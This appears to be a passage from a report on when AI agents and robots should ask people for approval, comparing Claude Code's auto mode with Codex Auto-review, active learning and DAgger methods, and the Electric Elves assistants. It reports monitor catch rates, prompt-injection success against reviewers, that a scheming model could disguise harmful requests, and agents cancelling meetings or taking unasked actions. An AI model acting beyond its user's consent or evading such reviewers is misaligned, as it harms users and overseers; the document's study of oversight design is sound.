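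The second check avoids 809 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. If that action carries a loss of 200, as in the earlier examples, the second check is worthwhile only if a false block carries a loss of more than about 0.26, compared with 2 for a request to a person. The loss from a simple retry may well be smaller than that. Some false blocks carry a larger loss because the user wanted exactly the blocked action and no other route exists. False blocks also count towards the limit of twenty. A long session would reach that limit about every 235 actions at a false-block rate of 8.5%, but only about every 5,000 at 0.4%.

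On a live system where a dangerous action costs 20,000, the second check would be worthwhile only if a false block cost more than about 26, so the stricter fast check alone would be better.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Laboratory error rates don't show how much harm users suffer. Anthropic looked for evidence of this harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

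Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind of session, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

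Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, and so more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode causes much more harm than manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode halves the harm. To test that, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random, at least among users who have no preference.

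### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. It starts from the sandbox. Actions inside the boundary run without review, and a separate Codex agent decides whether the others may go ahead. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 needed approval, and the reviewer allowed 713 of them.
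- Of the 7 that it denied, the agent found a safer alternative to 4 and stopped to ask the user about 3.

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3.

The reviewer can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs enough evidence that the user authorised high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and may deny it again.

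Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, this one can read the results of the agent's commands and look at files itself to fill in missing context, so it could check where a cancelled job's number came from. But it can also be exposed to hostile text in those results.

In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial oversteps and allowed 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the 83% that auto mode caught, because auto mode was tested on real cases. The 0.9% of approved requests that the reviewer blocked may overstate its rate of false blocks, since users approve some dangerous requests by reflex and a few of those blocks may have been correct.

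Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two reviewers. Even without a reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, moving from full access to Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, although that change also adds the sandbox.

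By design, Auto-review checks only requests to cross the boundary, so it wouldn't check the altered copy of Prettier. Trębacz and colleagues also say that it can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Current defaults and personal review

The two companies have chosen different defaults. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and Team plans in August 2026. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, recommends this setting for most tasks, and desktop app users have to enable Auto-review before they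 can select it. Within OpenAI, however, Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app in April.

The case for Anthropic's default is strong for routine work. In its study of 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and it didn't get worse as a session went on. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. But Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it may be a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

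This advice makes sense, even though people caught so little in the study, if they review far fewer actions and the stakes are higher. For example, an action might have a 2% chance of harm, the automatic reviewer might miss 17% of dangerous actions, and asking a person might count as a loss of 2. If the harm would be a loss of 200, the expected loss that gets past the reviewer is 0.68, so even a perfect human check isn't worth the request. If the harm would be a loss of 20,000, the expected loss is 68. A person who caught half of what the reviewer missed would prevent 34 of that. One who caught only 5%, about the testers' rate on the commands that got past the automatic reviewer, would prevent 3.4, which is still more than the loss from asking.

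A user also knows things the reviewer has to infer, such as which database is live and what the user meant by "clean up". Most of the reviewer's known mistakes are about whether the user had consented to an action, so a careful user may catch more of the actions it misses than testers did in a project that wasn't their own.

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when a session involves live infrastructure and checks each action manually. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid recursive deletions outright, and Kai Zhou switches to manual approval when Claude Code comments on colleagues' code. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so it is more significant that even they don't leave every action to it.

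Relying on users to switch modes works only if they realise beforehand that the work is risky, and Grigorev thought he was removing duplicates. A rule that always prompts before certain commands is safer, and Claude Code applies such rules even in auto mode. By default, auto mode now also blocks the Terraform command that deletes everything in a state file. To clear that block, Grigorev would have had to name what the agent should delete, which might have exposed the misunderstanding.

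But a question about the state file would have been even more useful. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to clarify what the user wants. An automatic reviewer can answer permission requests in the user's place, but it can't supply a fact that only the user knows. When a wrong assumption would do serious damage, users should therefore explicitly tell the agent to ask questions, or have it present a plan first.

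## Asking for labels, preferences and demonstrations during training

The answer to an approval prompt usually settles one action. If the system also learns from the answer, its later decisions improve too, so it may be worth asking about a case even when very little depends on that case, as in a random audit.

Take a program that files invoices. A misfiled invoice costs 1, a question costs 2, and the program is 70% sure where an invoice from a new supplier belongs. For that invoice alone, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.3, so the cost threshold rejects the question. But if the supplier will send 50 more invoices and the program would make the same guess each time, the answer is worth 0.3 × 51 = 15.3. With *F* for the expected saving on later cases, the rule becomes

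ask when *pH* + *F* > *c*.

Teaching a robot usually takes more effort than doing the job for it, so *F* has to be large enough to cover the difference. In a Lego-stacking experiment, *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022) sets the cost of a robot's attempt at 10, of a person doing the task at 100, and of a demonstration, which also completes the task, at 200. For two similar tasks, giving both to the person costs 200, while demonstrating the first and leaving the second to the robot costs 210. For three, the person costs 300 and teaching costs 220. If the taught skill works only half the time and a person has to repair each failure at a cost of another 100, teaching has the lower expected cost when there are at least four tasks.

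A robot that compared only immediate costs never asked for a demonstration, which cost 200, because even a guaranteed failure cost less (10 + 100). It therefore never improved. Another robot asked whenever its confidence was low, and collected demonstrations that helped little with the remaining parts. The planner that took later tasks into account had the lowest total cost.

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes COIL, a later planner that can also ask how the user wants something done. It learns to handle objects that will keep appearing, leaves one-off objects to the person, and doesn't ask for preferences it won't use. On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, it asked an average of 1.5 preference questions per run, against 14 for a rival method that asked whenever it was unsure, and its total cost was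 870 against 1,075. In one run the robot couldn't learn to pick up a shiny white mug. COIL gave all the mugs to the person after the first failed lesson, while the rival kept asking for more lessons. However, COIL has to know the tasks in advance, and outside a factory *F* is often little better than a guess.

### Which examples to label

Active learning is the study of which unlabelled examples a system should ask people to label. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, is to choose the example whose label the model predicts with the least confidence.

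Suppose a bank approves every application above a certain income, and a program has to find the cut-off from 1,000 applications sorted by income. It can ask a clerk for one decision at a time. It starts with the middle application, where the decision is most uncertain. If the clerk approves it, the cut-off must be lower, so the program next asks about the middle of the lower half. Ten questions are enough, because each one halves the possibilities and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Asking about ten applications picked at random would leave about 170 undecided on average.

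One wrong answer can ruin this search. Suppose the cut-off is at the 200th application and the clerk mistakenly rejects the 500th. The program then searches only the upper half, where the clerk approves everything. It concludes that the cut-off is just above the 500th and gets 300 applications wrong. A wrong label in a random sample would usually do less harm, because some of the other labels would contradict it.

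Real labels are noisy in just this way near a boundary, where people disagree too. A second rule tries to avoid the hopelessly ambiguous cases by training several models and asking about the examples on which they disagree. Here three models estimate the chance that a message is a complaint:

| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
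| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Uncertainty sampling can't choose between A and B. Sampling by disagreement selects B, because the models make conflicting predictions about it and at most one can be right. The models all give A roughly even odds, and two clerks might well label it differently, so its label would improve the models little.

Both rules can choose unrepresentative examples. Models may disagree about a badly damaged scan, but its label helps only with other damaged scans. Some methods therefore also select for variety. Like flagged cases, the labelled examples aren't a fair sample for measuring accuracy, because they weren't chosen at random. Random selection is hard to beat when labels are noisy, when the pool contains many unusual examples, or when the first model is so poor that its uncertainty estimates are uninformative.

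A recent test on language models shows gains that are real but modest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a small model predict which of two answers each of many invented people would prefer, then revealed the true preference for 20% of the comparisons. The score is 100 minus the remaining prediction error. These are the results for one of their collections:

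| How the method chose the comparisons | Average score | Score for the worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Active preference learning, which ranks by the model's certainty | 82.9 | 78.5 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Model's uncertainty | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Disagreement among three larger models | 87.4 | 83.6 |

Revealing a random fifth of the labels removes about a fifth of the error. Uncertainty sampling removed 27%, and selecting by disagreement removed 30%. For the people whose preferences the model predicted worst, uncertainty sampling was no better than random selection. Active preference learning removed only about 5% of the error, probably because it picks cases where the model is certain, and the model is usually right about those. Its designers meant it to pick useful training pairs rather than to correct labels.

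### Preference labels from people and from AI

Developers often train a language model on preferences. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The judge can be a person or another language model, which is far cheaper but misses some of what people care about.

Miranda and colleagues (2025) choose between human and AI labels with a router called HyPER. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of the two, then selects the mix with the best prediction. This differs from deferral, which depends on who is more likely to be right on a single case. A person may judge a pair better than the AI and still add almost nothing if the reward model already has hundreds of good labels on similar pairs.

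*RLTHF*, by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), looks for individual labels that are probably wrong:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs. The margin is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser.
3. Pairs with a large positive margin keep their labels. Where the margin is strongly negative, the software reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the doubtful region above that point.
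4. A new reward model learns from the corrected and trusted labels, and the process repeats.

On two standard datasets, this matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on human labels alone.

This method can miss mistakes that the language model makes consistently. If the language model always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn the same preference and give the wrong labels large margins. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted pairs, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data and is meant to reveal only a major mismatch.

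At a larger scale, people's answers can serve mainly to direct an AI labeller. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People carefully verified a small set, using search engines and other tools. Whenever the reward model got one of these pairs wrong, the software fetched up to eight similar pairs for language models to label, using human-labelled examples as a guide. It fetched four if the reward model was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the remaining selection ran without people. One resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison was nearly nine times its size and averaged 73.8.

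### Whose preferences get the human labels

All of these methods try to raise average quality, which can leave some people badly represented. The method that Ding and colleagues propose, WAPA, gives each possible question a value that depends on whose preference it would reveal. Up to a constant, the value is approximately

*s* · *w* · (*U* + 0.5)<sup>*ρ* − 1</sup>.

Here *s* is the expected error in the AI's label, *w* is the priority the designer gives the person, and *U*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the current labels represent that person. With *ρ* = 1, *U* has no effect. With *ρ* = −5, a question about someone at *U* = 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as an equally useful question about someone at *U* = 0.9.

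Larger reference models supply the estimate of *s*. If the small model gives one answer a probability *p* and the reference models give it *μ* on average, then

*s* = *μ*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *μ*)*p*<sup>2</sup>.

When the small model is undecided (*p* = 0.5), *s* is always 0.25. When it assigns a probability of 90% and the others assign 30%, *s* is 0.57. WAPA therefore requests labels for confident but disputed predictions, which uncertainty sampling never picks. In the test above, WAPA scored 90.4 on average and 87.5 for the worst-served tenth.

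Priorities strongly affected who got the labels. With *ρ* = 1, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people gave them over a third of all questions and raised their score by 9 to 10 points, but lowered everyone else's somewhat. With the doubled weight kept and *ρ* set to −5, the chosen group lost part of its gain and the others recovered most of their loss.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the labels. With 20% true labels, WAPA achieved on average 75% to 86% of the improvement from a full set of true labels, compared with 40% to 49% for uncertainty sampling. But in the two collections where they varied the priorities, the trained models' scores differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings. So most of the benefit after training came from finding the AI's errors, and little came from deciding whom to favour. The training experiments used synthetic people and preferences,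 so it is unclear how much of this would hold for real users, whose answers are less consistent.

### Learners that drift

A robot or game-playing program can learn by imitating an expert, but its mistakes put it in situations the expert never faced. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program that learned Super Mario Bros. from an expert player who always jumped well before an obstacle. When the program ended up right against an obstacle, it had no example to copy and stayed stuck.

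Suppose the learner errs with probability *ε* per step in situations the expert visits. An early mistake can cause mistakes at every later step, so the expected number of extra mistakes over *T* steps can reach *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if no mistake affected later steps.

In the DAgger algorithm, the learner acts, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. The bound on how much worse the learner does than the expert grows roughly in proportion to *T*, the number of steps in the task, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. In a kart-racing game on a track without barriers, training on more of the expert's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were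 all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

Each lap, however, required about 1,000 steering labels. Later methods try to get the same benefit from a small share of the situations.

### Asking within a budget

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands control to a person in response to either of two triggers. The first is novelty. Several copies of the robot's policy, trained on different samples of the data, each propose a movement. As in disagreement sampling, the robot hands over control if the proposals differ too much.

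Familiar tasks can also be difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The second trigger, risk, is 1 minus an estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, with later success counting for less. In a simulated version of the ring task, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts after training with both triggers, but in only 49 with either one removed.

The operator sets a budget instead of thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold sits at the 99th percentile of the scores in situations the robot has already visited. Novelty and risk can each trigger a handover, so the total can approach twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. To avoid rapid switching, the robot takes back control only when the risk has fallen below its usual level and its proposed actions are close to what the person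 is doing.

### A few supervisors for many robots

*Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), extends this to robots that share one policy, so teaching one robot improves them all. The index policies described earlier assume that robots' abilities stay fixed. Because the fleet learns, a supervisor must also weigh getting one robot moving again against teaching all of them.

The paper measures the result by return on human effort. With *N* robots and *M* supervisors, it is the expected value of

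(*M*/*N*) · (total reward) / (1 + total human time).

If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 3,000 tasks and use 500 units of human time, the return is 0.1 × 3,000/501, or about 0.6. A rising return means the robots are improving faster than they use up human time.

The best allocation rule sent supervisors first to stuck robots, then to those with the most uncertain policy, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, however, it left stuck robots idle, because a robot that could barely walk would soon fall again and supervisors helped more by giving demonstrations. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the rule's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Its lead was smaller on the hardest task, turning a cube in a robotic hand, and robots usually dropped the cube again after being rescued.

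Trained programs acted as the supervisors in those simulations. When two real people helped four robot arms push blocks, the lead shrank to a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the robots' uncertainty was a poor sign of when they needed help. If two pushes are equally good, people choose between them arbitrarily, so a robot that learns from them will be unsure even when it needs no help.

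### Asking when progress stops

Novelty and risk estimates depend on the robot's current policy, so they need updating whenever the robot learns. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead uses a separate, general-purpose model to estimate task progress from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help if estimated progress falls steadily by at least 0.05 over 75 steps, as when it drops something, or shows no upward trend over 225 steps, as when it keeps missing a grasp. The paper used the same settings for eight tasks, four of them on a real robot arm.

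These are the real robot's success rates without help, before training and after two rounds of corrections. Diff-DAgger asks for help when the robot's policy is uncertain about its proposed action.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
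| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

In 20 attempts at each of four tasks, robots trained with Reward-DAgger succeeded 51 times out of 80, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger and 42 for ThriftyDAgger. These differences are too small to show which method trains robots best. The evidence is stronger that Reward-DAgger makes fewer unnecessary requests. The other two methods often interrupted attempts that were going well, and in simulation Reward-DAgger's trigger could separate failures from successes with a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on every task.

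Li and colleagues measure the return on human effort more simply, dividing the success rate with help available by 1 plus the share of attempts in which the robot asked for help. After two rounds, Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77, ThriftyDAgger between 0.42 and 0.56, and Diff-DAgger between 0.48 and 0.77. On the real robot, an attempt in which the robot asked for help counted as a success if a person judged that the situation was still recoverable at the time of the request.

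This measure can favor a less reliable robot because it asks for less help. A robot that never asks and succeeds in 80% of attempts scores 0.8. One that asks in 30% of attempts and succeeds in 95% scores 0.73, although it fails a quarter as often. That ranking may suit stacking blocks, where a failure wastes a minute, but not handling glass.

Reward-DAgger asks for help only after something has visibly gone wrong, whereas KnowNo asks before acting. Asking sooner means more false alarms. In the simulated tasks, the trigger could reach 80% accuracy after about 20% of the allowed time, but it needed 30% to 45% of that time to reach 95%. Li and colleagues accept that asking this late makes the method unsuitable for high-risk work and for failures that are hard to reverse.

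### Who should start the intervention

In all these systems the robot decides when to ask. Alternatively, a person can watch and take over when they see trouble. Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with one such method, HG-DAgger, on the ring task. In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots.

| | Robot asks | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| One robot: interventions per successful attempt | 0.88 | 1.49 |
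| One robot: human actions per successful attempt | 43.6 | 20.3 |
| One robot: later success without help | 73% | 57% |
| Three robots: interventions | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Three robots: human actions | 179 | 198 |
| Three robots: tasks completed | 9.2 | 5.1 |

With one robot, the higher success rate came with more than twice as much human control per attempt, so part of the gain may simply reflect more teaching. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

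interventions × (cost of a switch + actions per intervention).

By that formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened people less only if switching to the robot and back took as much effort as about 38 actions. But the formula leaves out the effort of watching, which is the main drawback of letting the person decide when to step in. With three robots, the people who waited for requests also had time to play a memory game, while those who had to spot trouble themselves did nothing else and still completed fewer tasks.

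The case is more even when a single robot has an attentive expert beside it. A person can see that a sleeve has folded under itself when the robot's estimates show nothing unusual, and can step in before a failure. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding system that still relies on a person to take over, guide the robot back to a good position and release control. The paper expects interventions to become rarer as the robot improves, and treats their rate as a sign of whether it needs more teaching. A falling rate could also mean that the observer is tired, so it would need to be checked against how often the robot succeeds without help.

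## Changing how much the machine does alone

Under adjustable autonomy, the division of decisions between person and machine can change during operation. A good division can become a bad one if a robot learns from corrections and needs fewer of them, or if the person who supplies them becomes overloaded during the day. Fixed levels of automation describe the possible divisions, but a designer still needs a rule for moving between them.

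### Who or what triggers a change

In adaptive automation the system changes the level of automation, and in adaptable automation the person does. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) also considers splitting this authority, so that one side suggests a change and the other approves it.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's choice | A developer turns on manual approval before touching a live database | The person may be too busy, or may not notice the risk |
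| A schedule | An operator does the task by hand for ten minutes in every hour | Takes no account of the situation |
| An event | A fighter aircraft's computer takes the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent | Covers only events that the designer foresaw |
| Performance | The system hands a task back to someone who has missed several faults | Needs cases with known answers, and reacts after the misses |
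| Measured workload or alertness | Sensors detect that a controller's attention is fading | The measurements are indirect |

According to the National Academies, the aircraft system has saved lives but may also make pilots complacent. For the last trigger, *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements, then adjusts the automation to match. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* sets the goal of keeping workload within a range, because people with too little to do also lose track of the situation. The system should therefore give work back to people when their workload gets too low.

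People who change the level of automation themselves know when the change will happen and can prepare for it. A review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, found that adaptable automation, where the person changes the level, generally led to better performance and lower workload than adaptive automation, where the system changes it. People also preferred adaptable automation, though there are few studies. The drawback of adaptable automation is that people have the least time to adjust a setting when they most need relief. A system that proposes the change and waits for approval only partly solves this, since a busy person still has to respond to the proposal.

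### Ten minutes of manual control

Handing an automated task back to a person for a while can help them monitor it better afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, ran three 30-minute sessions in much the same flight simulation as the 1993 study of complacency. Participants had to catch engine-gauge faults that an automated system missed. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring badly did so. A control group never took over.

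In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the faults that the automation missed. Two of the groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, both caught significantly more of these faults than before.

This result is encouraging for anyone who supervises a reliable machine, but the experiment doesn't show why the manual spell helped. The control group's activity never changed, so the benefit may have come from practice at reading the gauges or from a break in the routine. The experiment also covers less than an hour after the manual spell, so it doesn't show how often a team would need to repeat it.

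The level of automation and the share of time it is used have different effects. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both. People did a control task with low, intermediate or high automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time and by hand for the rest, while also monitoring a second display. The level of automation mostly determined how well they performed and understood the control task. Performance was best with low automation, while intermediate automation improved understanding but not performance. The share of automated time mostly determined how high people felt their workload was and how well they monitored the second display. Their monitoring improved as that share rose.

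The benefits of automation level and schedule were not additive. Low automation was the best level overall, but its best results did not come with the longest automated periods. A designer therefore has to test the level and schedule together rather than choose each from a separate experiment.

The level of automation also matters if the person may have to take over unexpectedly. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed if it had been doing less for them.

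### Switching too often

Changing the level of automation takes attention and, as *What to Automate* (2013) points out, may temporarily lower the operator's performance, even when the change is meant to help. Suppose that handing a task to the machine saves a busy person 30 seconds of attention per minute, but handing it over and taking it back each take a minute of attention. The change is worthwhile only if it lasts more than four minutes. The busy spells that Horvitz and colleagues logged at Microsoft averaged 43 seconds, so a system that reacted to every one would add far more work than it removed.

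A common remedy is to use two thresholds. If the machine takes over a task when the person's workload reaches 80% of capacity and gives it back only when the workload falls below 50%, small fluctuations around 80% don't switch control back and forth. ThriftyDAgger's stricter condition for returning control to the robot has the same purpose.

Frequent changes also leave people unsure who is in control. A developer who thinks manual approval is on may type a loose instruction such as "tidy this up", expecting to see each step first. If the agent is running without prompts, the developer may see nothing until the work is done. The opposite mistake is to go to lunch believing that the agent is working when it is waiting the whole hour for approval. Permanently displaying who decides what would help prevent both mistakes, as would announcing each change and making it at a breakpoint in the work.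 The National Academies still list the best way to handle such transitions as an open research question.

### The Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave its members software assistants in a project called Electric Elves. Each assistant, named Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for a presentation and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday's first policy for deciding when to ask the user went wrong.

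Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers. One predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would let Friday decide alone. If the second set said to ask, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in a meeting room while Friday waited for an absent user to say whether they were coming. The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. That helped, but once the system was running around the clock it made some expensive mistakes:

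- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One meeting moved almost 50 times, because a Friday kept delaying it by five minutes.
- The Friday that cancelled the director's meeting also volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

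The learned rules contained no estimate of how harmful a mistake would be or how long the user would take to reply. The time limit made Friday act after five minutes whether it was about to announce a short delay or cancel the director's meeting. Because Friday decided one step at a time, it never compared ten short delays with one long one.

### Planning for a person who doesn't reply

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with planned sequences of transfers. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements to gain time, for example by delaying the meeting. H(5)A means that the agent asks the user and decides alone if it gets no reply within five minutes. The first version of Friday could only use H, and the second could only use H(5)A.

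The value of a sequence depends on how good each side's decision is likely to be, how soon the user may reply and what the waiting costs everybody else. For "ask, then decide alone at time *T*", it is

EU = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *f*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W*(*T*)],

where *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the expected values of the user's and the agent's decisions, *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until *t*, *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the chance of no reply by *T*.

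Suppose a meeting is about to start without the user. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's guess is worth 4. Keeping the others waiting for *t* minutes subtracts 0.1*t*<sup>2</sup>, which is about 1 after three minutes and 10 after ten, and delaying the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 2. On average, users at their desks replied in five minutes, and users on a handheld device away from the office replied in an hour. Suppose also that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long Friday has waited.

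Friday should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next moment, multiplied by the 6 points a reply would gain, exceeds the extra points lost by waiting. At the desk, the expected gain is 6/5 = 1.2 points per minute, and after *t* minutes waiting loses 0.2*t* points per minute, so Friday should stop waiting after six minutes. Away from the office, the expected gain is 0.1 points per minute, so it should stop after 30 seconds.

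| Sequence | User at the desk | User away |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once (A) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | 5.0 | −710 |
| Ask, decide alone after 5 minutes (H(5)A) | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Ask, decide alone at the best moment | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Delay the meeting, ask, decide alone at the best moment after the new start | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The five-minute limit is nearly ideal when the user is at the desk, but worse than not asking when the user is away. The delay is worthwhile for a user at the desk, who will probably reply within the extra 15 minutes. It isn't worthwhile for an absent user unless Friday's own decision is risky enough. If that decision were worth −10 instead of 4, the delay would improve the result for an absent user from −9.7 to −7.4.

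Scerri and colleagues' general results agree with this. A delay helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, and no single sequence is best in every situation. For randomly generated teams, the best sequence transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. As the penalty for delaying a meeting grew, the number of situations in which Friday should ask first rose and then fell, because Friday could safely decide alone when the penalty was small and safely rule out a delay when it was very large.

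The new Friday chose sequences automatically using a Markov decision process, a method that works out the best action in every possible state by taking into account what may follow. Each meeting had 2,800 states, which covered details including the time, the user's location and earlier delays. An infinite penalty ruled out a fourth delay. Users could also add firm rules, such as one prohibiting Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or one requiring it to ask in certain situations.

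Ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes alone. It never repeated the four serious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. But the users included the researchers themselves, and no comparison group kept using the old rules. Some people also began arriving early because they feared Friday would treat them as late and delay the meeting.

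A fixed sequence is enough when circumstances hardly vary. The stakes and reply times in choosing a presenter for the research meeting were much the same every week, so the researchers replaced the general planner with three lines of code that asked the team leader and then decided alone at a set point.

### How much a clean record proves

Friday's designers set its costs by hand. People can also give a machine more autonomy based on its record, as they do with a new employee, but they have to decide how long a clean record to require.

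If each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 50 clean actions, the failure rate could still be about 6%. As with clean audits, ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. An agent that deletes files 20 times a week would need almost three years to reach 3,000 deletions.

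The required record depends on the stakes. Under the cost threshold, an agent may proceed alone when *p* is below *c*/*H*, the cost of a request divided by the cost of the harm. Setting 3/*n* equal to this gives

*n* ≈ 3*H*/*c*.

With a request valued at 2 and a harm at 200, an agent needs 300 clean actions before acting alone. It needs only 30 if a rollback cuts the harm to 20, but 30,000 if the harm is 20,000. Agents can therefore earn autonomy quickly for reversible actions. For catastrophic ones, a clean record will rarely be long enough, so the case for autonomy has to rest on something else, such as a sandbox.

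All this assumes that the approved actions were good. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of harmful actions, *n* approvals without a rejection limit only *rp*, not the failure rate *p* itself. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, we could conclude from 3,000 straight approvals only that the failure rate is below about 0.7%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take 22,000 approvals.

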